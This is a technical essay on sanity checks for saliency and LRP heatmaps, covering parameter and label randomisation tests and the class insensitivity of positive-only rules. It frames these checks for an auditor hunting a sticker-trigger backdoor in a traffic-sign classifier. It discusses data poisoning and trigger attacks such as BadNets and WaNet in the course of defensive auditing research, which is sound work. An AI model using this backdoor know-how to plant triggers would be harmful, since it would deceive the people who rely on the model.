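A relevance map can add up to the class score and highlight the right object while having little to do with what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two sanity checks for this problem in 2018. The parameter randomisation test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. The label randomisation test compares the maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't be showing what the network learned.

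This matters for an audit because a backdoor exists only in a network's weights. Suppose an auditor runs the 50 sign with the sticker through a backdoored network and a clean one of the same design. A method that ignores the weights gives the same map for both networks, so even if the sticker is bright on the map, that isn't evidence of a backdoor.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. In the cascading version, they started at the output layer and randomised each layer in turn until the whole network was random. In the independent version, they randomised one layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, which shows more directly how much a method depends on that layer.

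The ImageNet experiments used Inception v3, a pre-trained classifier whose weights were randomised block by block in 17 steps. Other experiments used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On MNIST they reached 99.2% and 98.7% test accuracy respectively. The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

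They measured the likeness of two maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels by their signed scores and compares the two orders.
- The same correlation on absolute values ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two maps.
- A histogram of gradients counts the edge directions in each 16 × 16 pixel cell, and the measure is the correlation between the two sets of counts.

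They used the last two only on ImageNet. As a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared the gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. Values well above zero therefore mean that two maps have something in common, though it may come from the image rather than the network.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed with the weights. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail. For one network that estimates children's age from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable whether the network was trained or completely random.

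Part of this failure came from a bug in the original code. Sixt and colleagues got different Guided Backpropagation maps and confirmed that the bug had kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. The X-ray example randomised every layer, so it may overstate the problem. Guided Backpropagation still failed when Sixt and colleagues ran the test themselves, because its maps stayed the same after they randomised the last layer.

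For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the signed correlation with the original maps fell to about zero, but the outline of the object stayed visible. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, which don't change when the weights do. To isolate this effect, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with two different sets of random numbers and multiplied each by the same image. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially for images of digits, where the background is zero.

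A short calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let $g$ and $g'$ be independent standard normal numbers, drawn afresh for each pixel. The signed maps $xg$ and $xg'$ are then uncorrelated. For the absolute maps, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

$$\text{corr}(|xg|, |xg'|) = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\,\text{Var}(|x|)}{\text{E}[x^2] - \frac{2}{\pi}\,(\text{E}|x|)^2},$$

with averages taken over the pixels. If a fifth of the pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0, this comes to 0.58. Two gradients with nothing in common therefore give clearly similar maps once the signs are gone.

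### Resemblance to an edge detector

An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no training and no classifier, so it can't explain a classification. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with various saliency maps and found that some looked strikingly similar. They warned of confirmation bias, since a person who sees the outline of a bird on a map will readily accept it as the reason for the answer "bird".

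They also worked out why a random network can produce such outlines. Take a network with a single 3 × 3 filter $w$, applied at every position of the image, followed by a ReLU and a sum:

$$S = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units, and at most nine units take the pixel as input. In a uniform region, all nine receive the same input, so they are all active or all inactive, and every pixel there has the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. This happens with almost any filter, trained or untrained.

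A yellow-green square sticker on a white sign could stand out on a heatmap just because it has sharp edges. An auditor can check this by computing heatmaps of the same image for a copy of the network with random weights or, better, for a clean network trained for the same task. The sticker is suspicious only to the extent that it gets more relevance in the audited network than in the comparison network.

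### What carries over to LRP

The study's main experiments leave out LRP. An appendix contains one cascading test of the epsilon rule, on MNIST, but doesn't test the other rules. Otherwise Adebayo and colleagues mention LRP only to say that the epsilon rule gives the same map as gradient times input in a network with only ReLUs and no biases, though the two maps match exactly only for LRP-0.

The results for gradient times input therefore apply to LRP-0 in ReLU networks. The signs in an LRP-0 map depend on the weights, but the visible outline comes largely from the image. A bright sticker can get strong relevance of either sign just because its pixel values are large. Dividing the map by the pixel values would remove this effect but would leave the plain gradient, which does not sum to the class score.

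The results for gradient times input may not hold for the gamma rule, the positive-only rule or most composites, because their maps differ from gradient times input. The positive-only rule's maps also don't mix signs, so they can't show the change of sign that separated trained from random networks for gradient times input. These rules need their own tests, and Sixt and colleagues found that several commonly used rules fail.

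### Shuffled labels

For the label randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained networks until they predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. Because these labels had no relation to the images, the networks could do this only by memorising individual images, and they did no better than guessing on new ones.

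Guided Backpropagation maps did change, but they still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Many signs flipped in the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the digit remained easy to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake such a map, from a network trained on shuffled labels, for a legitimate explanation. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on MNIST in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, using integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the pixel values. Without the multiplication, the maps of the network trained on shuffled labels looked random and showed almost nothing of the digit.

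The label randomisation test is closer to the auditor's problem than the parameter test. A trigger relies on a planted link between a feature and a label, and the two networks being compared differ only in which links they learned. Both are fully trained, so the comparison doesn't depend on how an untrained network behaves. A method that gives the same maps for both cannot show that a network learned "sticker means 80".

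Passing the label randomisation test is weaker evidence, because shuffling the labels destroys every link between image and label, whereas poisoning adds one link and leaves the others alone. A method could respond to the shuffling and still miss the added link.

Failing the label randomisation test isn't fully conclusive either. The background of an MNIST image is empty, so even a network that memorises randomly labelled images has to use the digit's pixels. A map that highlights the digit may therefore be correct for both this network and one trained on the true labels.

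A label test designed for backdoors would use two training sets with the same images, including the signs with stickers. Those signs would be labelled "80" in one set and "50", their true label, in the other. Any difference in the sticker's relevance would then come from the planted link between the sticker and the label "80". For label-consistent poisoning, where every label is already correct, the comparison set could spread the same number of stickers evenly over all classes.

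### Passing by producing noise

Any kind of change in a method's maps counts towards passing both tests. A method that ignored the image and used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would produce useless maps, yet it would pass both tests perfectly, because any change to the weights would produce an entirely different map.

A milder form of the problem affects real methods. The gradient in a deep network is noisy, and two noisy maps correlate weakly even if their underlying patterns agree. Part of the gradient's good result could therefore come from noise rather than sensitivity to the weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that random weights made the network's output less smooth, which made the numerical approximation behind integrated gradients less accurate. This approximation error can also change the maps.

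### Signed and unsigned maps

Whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure. Sundararajan and Taly, who helped develop integrated gradients, objected in 2018 that taking absolute values discards the information that had changed. Adebayo and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation and reported results with and without absolute values. On signed values, integrated gradients looks highly sensitive to the weights.

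The objection is sound about the method, but people often look at heatmaps in a single colour, without signs. The object's outline misleads them just as much when the signs have changed. The sign can be essential for a trigger. In the two-input network from the previous section, LRP-0 gave the object $-6$ and the trigger 9. Without the signs, both look like strong reasons for the target class, although the object counts against it.

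Kokhlikyan and colleagues found a similar disagreement between measures on an Inception network. The signed rank correlation for integrated gradients dropped to nearly zero as soon as they randomised the last layer, whether or not they multiplied by the pixel values. But SSIM was almost twice as high with the multiplication as without it. They recommend always comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

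### Dependence on the task and the network

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that the images in the original tests made saliency methods too likely to fail. An MNIST image contains only one digit, and most ImageNet photographs show one centred object. An untrained convolutional network can already respond to such an object, so maps from both the trained and the untrained network may correctly highlight it.

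They described the task as a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learned and which images the test uses. Let $S(x; M)$ be the saliency map of image $x$ for network $M$. If $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ an untrained one, the effect of training on the map is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

The original test covers only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld designed other tasks, in which the correct map for a trained network should differ from that for an untrained one. They then compared the plain gradient, which had passed the original test, with Guided Backpropagation, which had failed it.

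In one experiment they deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. On both tasks, both methods gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. The random network's maps covered both of the joined photographs, while the trained network's maps covered only the one that determined the label.

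Yona and Greenfeld's third experiment comes closest to a patch trigger. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Each reached 99% accuracy. For the same image, both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. This is encouraging because the maps highlighted a small added pattern only when the network used it. A backdoor is a harder case, since the same network has to recognise both the sign and the sticker. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, and they didn't test LRP.

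Their argument is only a partial defence of Guided Backpropagation. One engineered task with different maps is enough to make $\Lambda(x)$ non-zero, so their revised test is very easy to pass. They acknowledge that it may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. An auditor of a traffic-sign classifier works with images that each contain one large object, much like those in the tasks on which Guided Backpropagation failed.

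The result of the parameter test also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the test on three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored the maps of the randomised networks on six visual criteria, such as whether the map still resembled an edge detector. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and only 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are the same on that network, which explains the score of 7.

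On Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern. SSIM stayed high because the grids resembled each other, even though the centre of the pattern moved across the image. A high score may therefore come from an artefact of the network's design and be weak evidence about the explanation method. In text classification, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that integrated gradients was sensitive to the weights even though it multiplies by the input. They summed the scores over all the numbers that represent a word, which cancelled out the input's pattern. Whether a method passes or fails therefore depends on the network and the kind of data.

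### Repaired versions of the parameter test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Several of them work at Fraunhofer HHI, which co-developed LRP, so they had some interest in a test that is fair to LRP. Besides the trouble with signs and noise, they identified a problem with the order of randomisation. A cascade from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and their features still pass through the random layers above, so a correct map might change only a little. They recommended starting from the bottom or comparing the trained network only with the fully random one.

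Their first version, Smooth MPRT, deals with noise. It adds slight random noise to the image $N$ times, averages the resulting maps, and only then measures the likeness $\rho$ between the trained and the randomised network:

$$\rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ and $\hat{e}_i$ are the trained and randomised networks' maps for noisy copy $i$. With $N = 50$, the SSIM of gradient-based methods rose strongly, while that of Guided Backpropagation and the positive-only LRP rule barely changed. The gradient's advantage in the original test therefore came partly from noise, but the largest gap between methods only shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one ImageNet network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Averaging also changes the method being tested, since an auditor who looks at a single noisy gradient map doesn't see the average.

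Efficient MPRT does without a likeness measure. It sorts the values on a map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise in entropy after complete randomisation:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The idea is that a random network should have a more disordered map. This changed the ranking of methods considerably and put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the original finding. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset, and in some, random maps ranked slightly above real methods, including Grad-CAM and the epsilon rule.

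The entropy score has a weakness for finding triggers, because it depends only on how many pixels have each value, not on where they are. It can detect that a map became more disordered, but it would stay the same if all the relevance moved from the sticker to the sky.

Hedström and colleagues then measured the reliability of the original test and their new versions. A reliable test should give stable results under tiny changes to the images or weights and different results under large ones. They combined both requirements into a score from 0 to 1. In all 16 comparisons, at least one new version scored higher than the original, though often by less than the uncertainty. No version scored above 0.74. The explanations from every method they examined changed at least somewhat when they randomised the weights, so they concluded that all the methods pass the test in its simple yes-or-no form.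 Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, likewise warn against using randomisation as the main criterion for choosing or rejecting a method.

More recent work still uses the test, sometimes randomising layers in more than one order. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) applies both kinds of cascade and single-layer randomisation to a method that explains distances between images. Rank correlations lay between $-0.18$ and 0.30, except when the fourth layer alone was shuffled, which left a correlation of 0.92 that neither cascade revealed. Either the method hardly responds to that layer or the layer contributes little to the network's output, and the test can't distinguish the two.

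*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) tests a modified vision transformer in which each image patch makes a separate contribution to the class score. The contributions form a saliency map that adds up to the score, as an LRP map is supposed to. Randomising the final classification layer alone brought the correlation with the original map below 0.5, and it stayed low when further layers were randomised. This is good evidence that a map can satisfy conservation and also depend on the weights. The modified design is less accurate than a comparable standard transformer, scoring 75.0% on ImageNet against 83.6%. An auditor who receives an ordinary transformer can't use these maps, because they exist only for the modified design.

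## Why some LRP rules ignore the last layers, and whether that matters

The last layers of a classifier determine how much each feature counts towards each class. In a backdoored traffic-sign network, earlier layers may detect a red ring, a digit and a yellow-green square, but the backdoor works only if later weights make the square count towards the "80" class. An LRP map that doesn't depend on those weights can't show this link, even if the square is the brightest region on the map.

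Sixt and colleagues found this weakness in several popular rules, including the positive-only rule. They used 200 validation images and three networks. One was a small network with four convolutional and two dense (fully connected) layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The other two were the standard ImageNet classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers, the last three of which are dense. ResNet-50 has a single dense layer, and its skip connections carry activations unchanged past groups of layers.

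### Explaining a random class

Their simplest test, the random-logit test, does not change the network. They computed one map for the image's true class and one for a randomly chosen class, then measured the SSIM between the two. The positive-only rule gave almost identical maps, with an SSIM very close to 1. Methods such as LRP-0 and DeepLIFT scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

For one photograph, the positive-only rule produced almost identical maps for VGG-16's "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" scores. After both maps were scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was only 0.000371. The rule is class-insensitive, meaning that its map looks the same whichever class score it explains.

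Sixt and colleagues also ran the parameter randomisation test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), starting at the last layer. The methods fell into the same two groups. Positive-only maps stayed similar even after the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so they also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher SSIM score.

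Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already observed this class insensitivity in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They tested AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the $z^B$ rule at the pixels. For each image, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten randomly chosen classes together. All four maps looked nearly the same, although the relevance in each added up to the score it explained.

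Sixt and colleagues traced the problem to the absence of negative relevance. Gu and colleagues blamed the ReLUs and pooling layers, which determine which neurons are active. Only active neurons can receive relevance, so the same ones receive it for every class. That can't be the whole explanation, because LRP-0 works with the same active neurons and its maps do change with the class.

### How relevance loses the class

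Once an image has gone through the network, all activations are fixed. The positive-only rule then divides relevance at each layer in fixed proportions, which form a matrix $Z_l^+$. None of its entries is negative. If $v_c$ is the relevance at the output when we explain class $c$, the map is

$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, v_c .$$

Only the starting vector $v_c$ depends on the class, so whether two classes get different maps depends on what the product of matrices does to their starting vectors.

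Suppose there are two features, and every layer passes relevance back through the same matrix:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Class A starts with all its relevance on one feature and class B with all of it on the other. The last column gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Cosine similarity |
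|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.923 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.997 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

Every vector in the table sums to 1, so relevance is conserved exactly. Each layer shrinks the difference between the classes to a fifth of its previous size, so after three layers a heatmap would hardly show it. After 16 layers the difference would be about $7 \times 10^{-12}$.

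Sixt and colleagues proved a general version. The product of a long sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\gamma^\top$. Multiplying it by any vector $v$ gives

$$c\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c .$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the class can change the strength or sign of the map but not its pattern $c$. This happens because multiplying the first matrix by another non-negative matrix replaces its columns with mixtures of the old ones. If we picture the columns as arrows, each mixture points somewhere between the old arrows, so the arrows spread a little less with each layer.

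The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The example shows why the last condition is necessary. With 1 and 0 in place of 0.6 and 0.4, each feature would pass all its relevance straight down, and the two classes would stay separate.

Negative entries can also keep the classes distinct. A 2×2 matrix with 1.6 on the diagonal and $-0.6$ elsewhere still conserves relevance, because its columns sum to 1. After three layers, class A has (5.824, −4.824) and class B has (−4.824, 5.824), so the difference between them has grown more than tenfold instead of vanishing. LRP-0 can produce matrices like this, which may help explain why its maps are noisy, since they also amplify meaningless differences.

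### Convergence in trained networks

The theorem is about infinitely many matrices, so it doesn't settle what happens in a network with 16 layers. Sixt and colleagues first simulated this case by multiplying random non-negative matrices with the shapes of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product were identical to within rounding error.

For trained networks, they devised a measure called cosine similarity convergence. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with one set of random numbers, then with another, and passed both sets down through the lower layers using the rule under test. If the two sets point in nearly the same direction at the bottom, the starting relevance made little difference. They used five random vectors per image, or 1,000 paths in all. For convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each location.

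The positive-only rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median similarity on the small network exceeded 0.999999, so six layers are enough for it to converge. Nearly every method tested, apart from LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, reached at least 0.99.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | Converges very fast | Converges very fast |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | Converges | Converges |
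| Alpha-beta, α = 5, β = 4 | Converges less, noisy maps | Converges considerably |
| Composite of LRP-0 and alpha-beta | Converges only below the dense layers | Converges |
| LRP-0 | Doesn't converge | Doesn't converge |
| DeepLIFT | Doesn't converge | Doesn't converge |

The alpha-beta rows show that having some negative relevance doesn't prevent convergence. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the usual setting, the positive part still dominates. DeepLIFT also separates positive and negative contributions, but its rule for linear layers lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

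The table omits the gamma rule because it wasn't tested. The rule has negative entries when $\gamma$ is small and approaches the positive-only rule as $\gamma$ grows, so its behaviour probably depends on the value of $\gamma$.

Few people noticed that these rules ignore the last layers. Sixt and colleagues point out that there is no correct map to compare with, so it's easy to blame a strange map on the network. The usual test images also show only one kind of object. If a photograph shows only a cat, a map that highlights the cat looks right whether or not it depends on the class being explained.

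### Composites

The usual remedy is to use different rules in different layers. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested such composites in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, with LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The team, which included Binder, Samek and Lapuschkin (formerly Bach) from the original LRP paper, acknowledged that the alpha-beta rule tends to highlight similar features regardless of the class when applied to the whole network. On a photograph with a cat and a dog, the composites highlighted different areas for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog".

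They then measured the share of positive relevance inside the box around the object being explained. Pascal VOC photographs often show several kinds of object, while each ImageNet image in the test had boxes for only one class. A "small" box covers at most a quarter of the image.

| Rule | Pascal VOC, all objects | Pascal VOC, small objects | ImageNet, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 |
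| LRP-0 | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 |
| Positive-only | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 |
| Equal relevance everywhere | 0.322 | 0.100 | 0.547 |

The positive-only rule did slightly better than the composite on ImageNet but clearly worse on Pascal VOC, where the composite put almost twice as much relevance in the right place for small objects. The two datasets also involved different networks, so the number of objects per image may not explain the whole gap, but one would expect a rule that highlights every object for every class to do worse on images with several objects.

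A sign with a sticker resembles a Pascal VOC photograph in some ways. The sign is evidence for "50", and the very small sticker is evidence for "80". The positive-only rule did worst under these conditions.

Sixt and colleagues examined the same kind of composite and judged it less favourably. When they randomised the weights of VGG-16, the maps changed, but the changes mostly brightened or dimmed whole areas and left the fine structure within them intact. Relevance doesn't converge in the dense layers, where LRP-0 applies, so those layers can still send more relevance to one part of the image than to another. Once the alpha-beta rule applies, the detail at each location becomes nearly independent of the class.

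For a patch trigger, it may be enough for the map to show how much relevance each area gets. An auditor mainly wants to know whether the corner with the sticker gets more relevance for "80" than for "50", and doesn't need an accurate outline of the sticker. An LRP composite could therefore still be useful on a network like VGG-16.

On ResNet-50, however, the composite didn't prevent convergence across the image. That network averages each channel over all locations before its only dense layer, so the dense layer can't directly weight one location more than another. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 × 7 locations, and a few successive 3 × 3 filters are enough to combine information from most of it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested VGG-16 and CaffeNet, which both have several dense layers, so their good results may not carry over to networks with only one.

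### Subtracting one map from another

Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP. It computes the usual map $R$ for a class, computes a second map $R_{\text{dual}}$ for everything that isn't that class, and keeps what is left over:

$$R_{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

$R_{\text{dual}}$ comes from either spreading the same score evenly over all the other classes or reversing the sign of the weights that lead to the explained class. The contrastive maps did better than ordinary LRP in tests of object localisation and pixel removal.

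In the two-feature example, subtracting B's map from A's after three layers gives (0.008, −0.008), and the $\max$ leaves 0.008 on the feature that favours class A. This is the correct feature, but the result depends on a small difference between the maps that hasn't yet vanished. Sixt and colleagues reported that contrastive maps look like the faint difference between their cat and dog maps, and concluded that the convergence problem remains.

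Subtracting one class's relevance map from another's probably works best when few layers lie between the output and the pixels. In a deep network with many features and the same matrix at every layer, the difference between the two maps would usually settle into one fixed pattern, and the classes would affect only its size and sign. Real layers have different matrices, so this is only a rough guide.

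### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder and colleagues objected to using randomisation tests to rank methods. Five of the six authors (all except Weber) had helped write the 2015 paper that introduced LRP, so they had an obvious interest in the result, but their arguments can be checked independently.

They began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. In an occlusion test, they replaced the 30 most relevant patches of an image one after another with blurred copies and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. If the relevance map is good, the probability should fall quickly. They averaged the results over 1,000 ImageNet images on each of three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test, the order was roughly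 the reverse.

Part of their explanation is the advantage that noisy maps have in such tests. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps,

$$\text{SSIM} = L \cdot \frac{C + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{C + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)},$$

where $L$ compares the patches' average values and is at most 1, and $C$ is a small constant. If the covariance can't be negative, SSIM is lowest when it is zero, and random noise achieves that. The score is then at most

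$$\frac{C}{C + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}.$$

With a typical $C$ of 0.0009 and a variance of 0.01 in each patch, that is about 0.04, close to a perfect result. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalised maps, so changing the measure wouldn't solve the problem.

Their other argument is that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers become random. Write the network as

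$$f(x) = g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and $g$ is the upper part, which gets random ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some pixel, then neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is. That pixel should have no relevance before or after the randomisation. In their VGG-16 example, a lake and a lawn stayed irrelevant after they randomised everything above layer 12, while the outline of a fish and a golf ball stayed visible.

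Strong activations tend to persist as well. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another group, and that a neuron combines them with random weights centred on zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right),$$

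where the $n$ are the sizes of the groups. For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, this is about 6%. With nine times as many weak activations as strong ones, it rises to about 17%. Whatever activates the lower layers strongly will therefore usually contribute a lot to the output of a random upper part too.

Skip connections are another reason LRP maps can be insensitive to the last layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, much of the signal bypassed it, so the class scores before and after were strongly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, and they showed that the relevance passing through the skip connection stayed almost the same. A completely different map would therefore have misrepresented this network.

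They accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but reject the idea that a larger change indicates a better method. Later work has mostly adopted this modest view. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one only as a complementary diagnostic for its LRP-based maps.

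A strict yes-or-no check is very easy to pass, though. The cat and dog maps would pass even though they differed by only a tiny amount. A useful check would need a threshold, and choosing one would again require deciding how much a faithful map should change.

### Alignment with the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer another explanation, which covers Guided Backpropagation as well as the positive-only rule. Both rules discard negative terms on the way back through the network. Zheng and colleagues argue that this pulls the map towards the input image itself. They measure the alignment between a map $R$ and an image $x$ by their cosine similarity:

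$$\alpha(R, x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\|R\|\,\|x\|}$$

Let $x = (1, 0)$ be a two-pixel image, and let two neurons have the weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons are active because their weight vectors have a positive dot product with $x$. If the output depends on them with the weights 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 1.2), which is perpendicular to the image. Discarding the negative term leaves (0.8, 0.6), which has an alignment of 0.8 with the image. Zheng and colleagues proved that with enough random neurons in one hidden layer, and weights that favour no direction, discarding the negative terms leaves approximately the image.

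On VGG-16, alignment rose as these rules were applied to more layers. It was higher in a network with random weights than in the trained one. The trained network's maps lost background such as leaves and branches but kept the edges of a bird. Random weights therefore don't prevent alignment, which would explain why the maps change little in the parameter randomisation test.

Zheng and colleagues tested their account against the other two. To challenge Sixt and colleagues' rank-1 explanation, they set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a dense layer. The maps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them nearly intact. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence against the rank-1 explanation, which they read as predicting that no change to the top layers matters. But the experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, which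 excludes matrices with zero columns or columns at right angles. Deleting nearly all the weights could easily produce such matrices.

In an experiment meant to challenge Binder and colleagues, relevance was sent back from only the strongest 10% of activations in a layer, and then from only the weakest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed when relevance started in the lower layers but were practically the same when it started in the upper layers. Strong activations therefore can't be the main reason the upper-layer maps stay the same. Convergence also predicts this result for the positive-only rule, since the starting point in an upper layer hardly affects the map. Apart from I/O details, the alignment account and the rank-1 theorem are consistent here. Relevance loses class information as it moves down the network, and what remains resembles the parts of the image that activate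 the network.

### What survives the reply

The random-logit result is almost unaffected, because Binder and colleagues randomised weights throughout and didn't report a test that changes the explained class. Their argument about persistent features does apply to some extent, since two classes in one network share all the layers below the last. A patch of sky that activates nothing should be irrelevant to both classes, so the correct maps will have something in common. But a cat and a dog depend on different features of a photograph, so their maps should differ more than an SSIM close to 1 allows.

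Noise can make an uninformative method look sensitive, so the scores of 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods are weak evidence in their favour. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, judging by eye, found that LRP-0's maps on VGG-16 highlighted much the same areas for the cat and the dog. But noise doesn't explain why the positive-only rule's maps are nearly identical. The convergence measure, which doesn't use SSIM or randomised weights, supports the same conclusion about that rule.

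The weight-randomisation result is weaker because some similarity after randomisation is legitimate, and nobody knows how much a correct map would keep. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so the argument about them doesn't apply to it, but the argument about strong activations does.

The occlusion results are compatible with class insensitivity. On an image with one main object, blurring that object lowers the predicted class's score, so a map that highlights the object for every class does well. Binder and colleagues note that blurring creates unnatural images and that other ways of covering a region would give different results. For the two networks whose maps they display, they used composites, with LRP-0 or the epsilon rule in the dense layers, so this evidence supports composites more than the positive-only rule.

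The criticism holds for the positive-only rule and for alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ when either is used in every layer. It also holds for composite rules on ResNet-50, but only partly on VGG-16. It doesn't apply to LRP-0, though that rule is noisy.

### Consequences for triggers

These LRP experiments used ordinary images, so we can only infer what their results mean for triggers. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who planted four kinds of backdoor in ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They computed Guided Backpropagation maps, which are also insensitive to the last layers, and report that the maps correctly highlighted the triggers.

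They then fed each map back into the network as if it were an image. Let $A$ be the features that enter the last dense layer and $v_k$ the weights for class $k$, with an asterisk for the values when the input is the map. Their score, multiplying feature by feature, is

$$S = 1 - \frac{\|v_k^* A^* - v_k A\|_1}{\|v_k A\|_1}.$$

The score is 1 if the map produces the same contributions to the class score as the full image. Scores were high for BadNets and for an attack that varies the trigger's position, so the highlighted information was enough for the decision. Scores were low for WaNet and for an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, and the decision seemed to depend on the rest of the image as well. Running the network again gives evidence about the decision that the heatmap alone doesn't.

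A class-insensitive LRP map may highlight a sticker simply because the sticker activates the early layers strongly. Suppose that one number stands for the relevance of the sign and another for that of the sticker, and that each layer passes relevance back through

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.15 \\ 0.6 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The relevance for "50" starts entirely on the sign, as (1, 0), and the relevance for "80" starts entirely on the sticker, as (0, 1). After three layers, the sticker has 80% of the relevance in the map for "80" and 79% in the map for "50", where it started with none. An auditor who looked only at the map for "80" would find the trigger, but only by luck, because the two maps are now almost the same.

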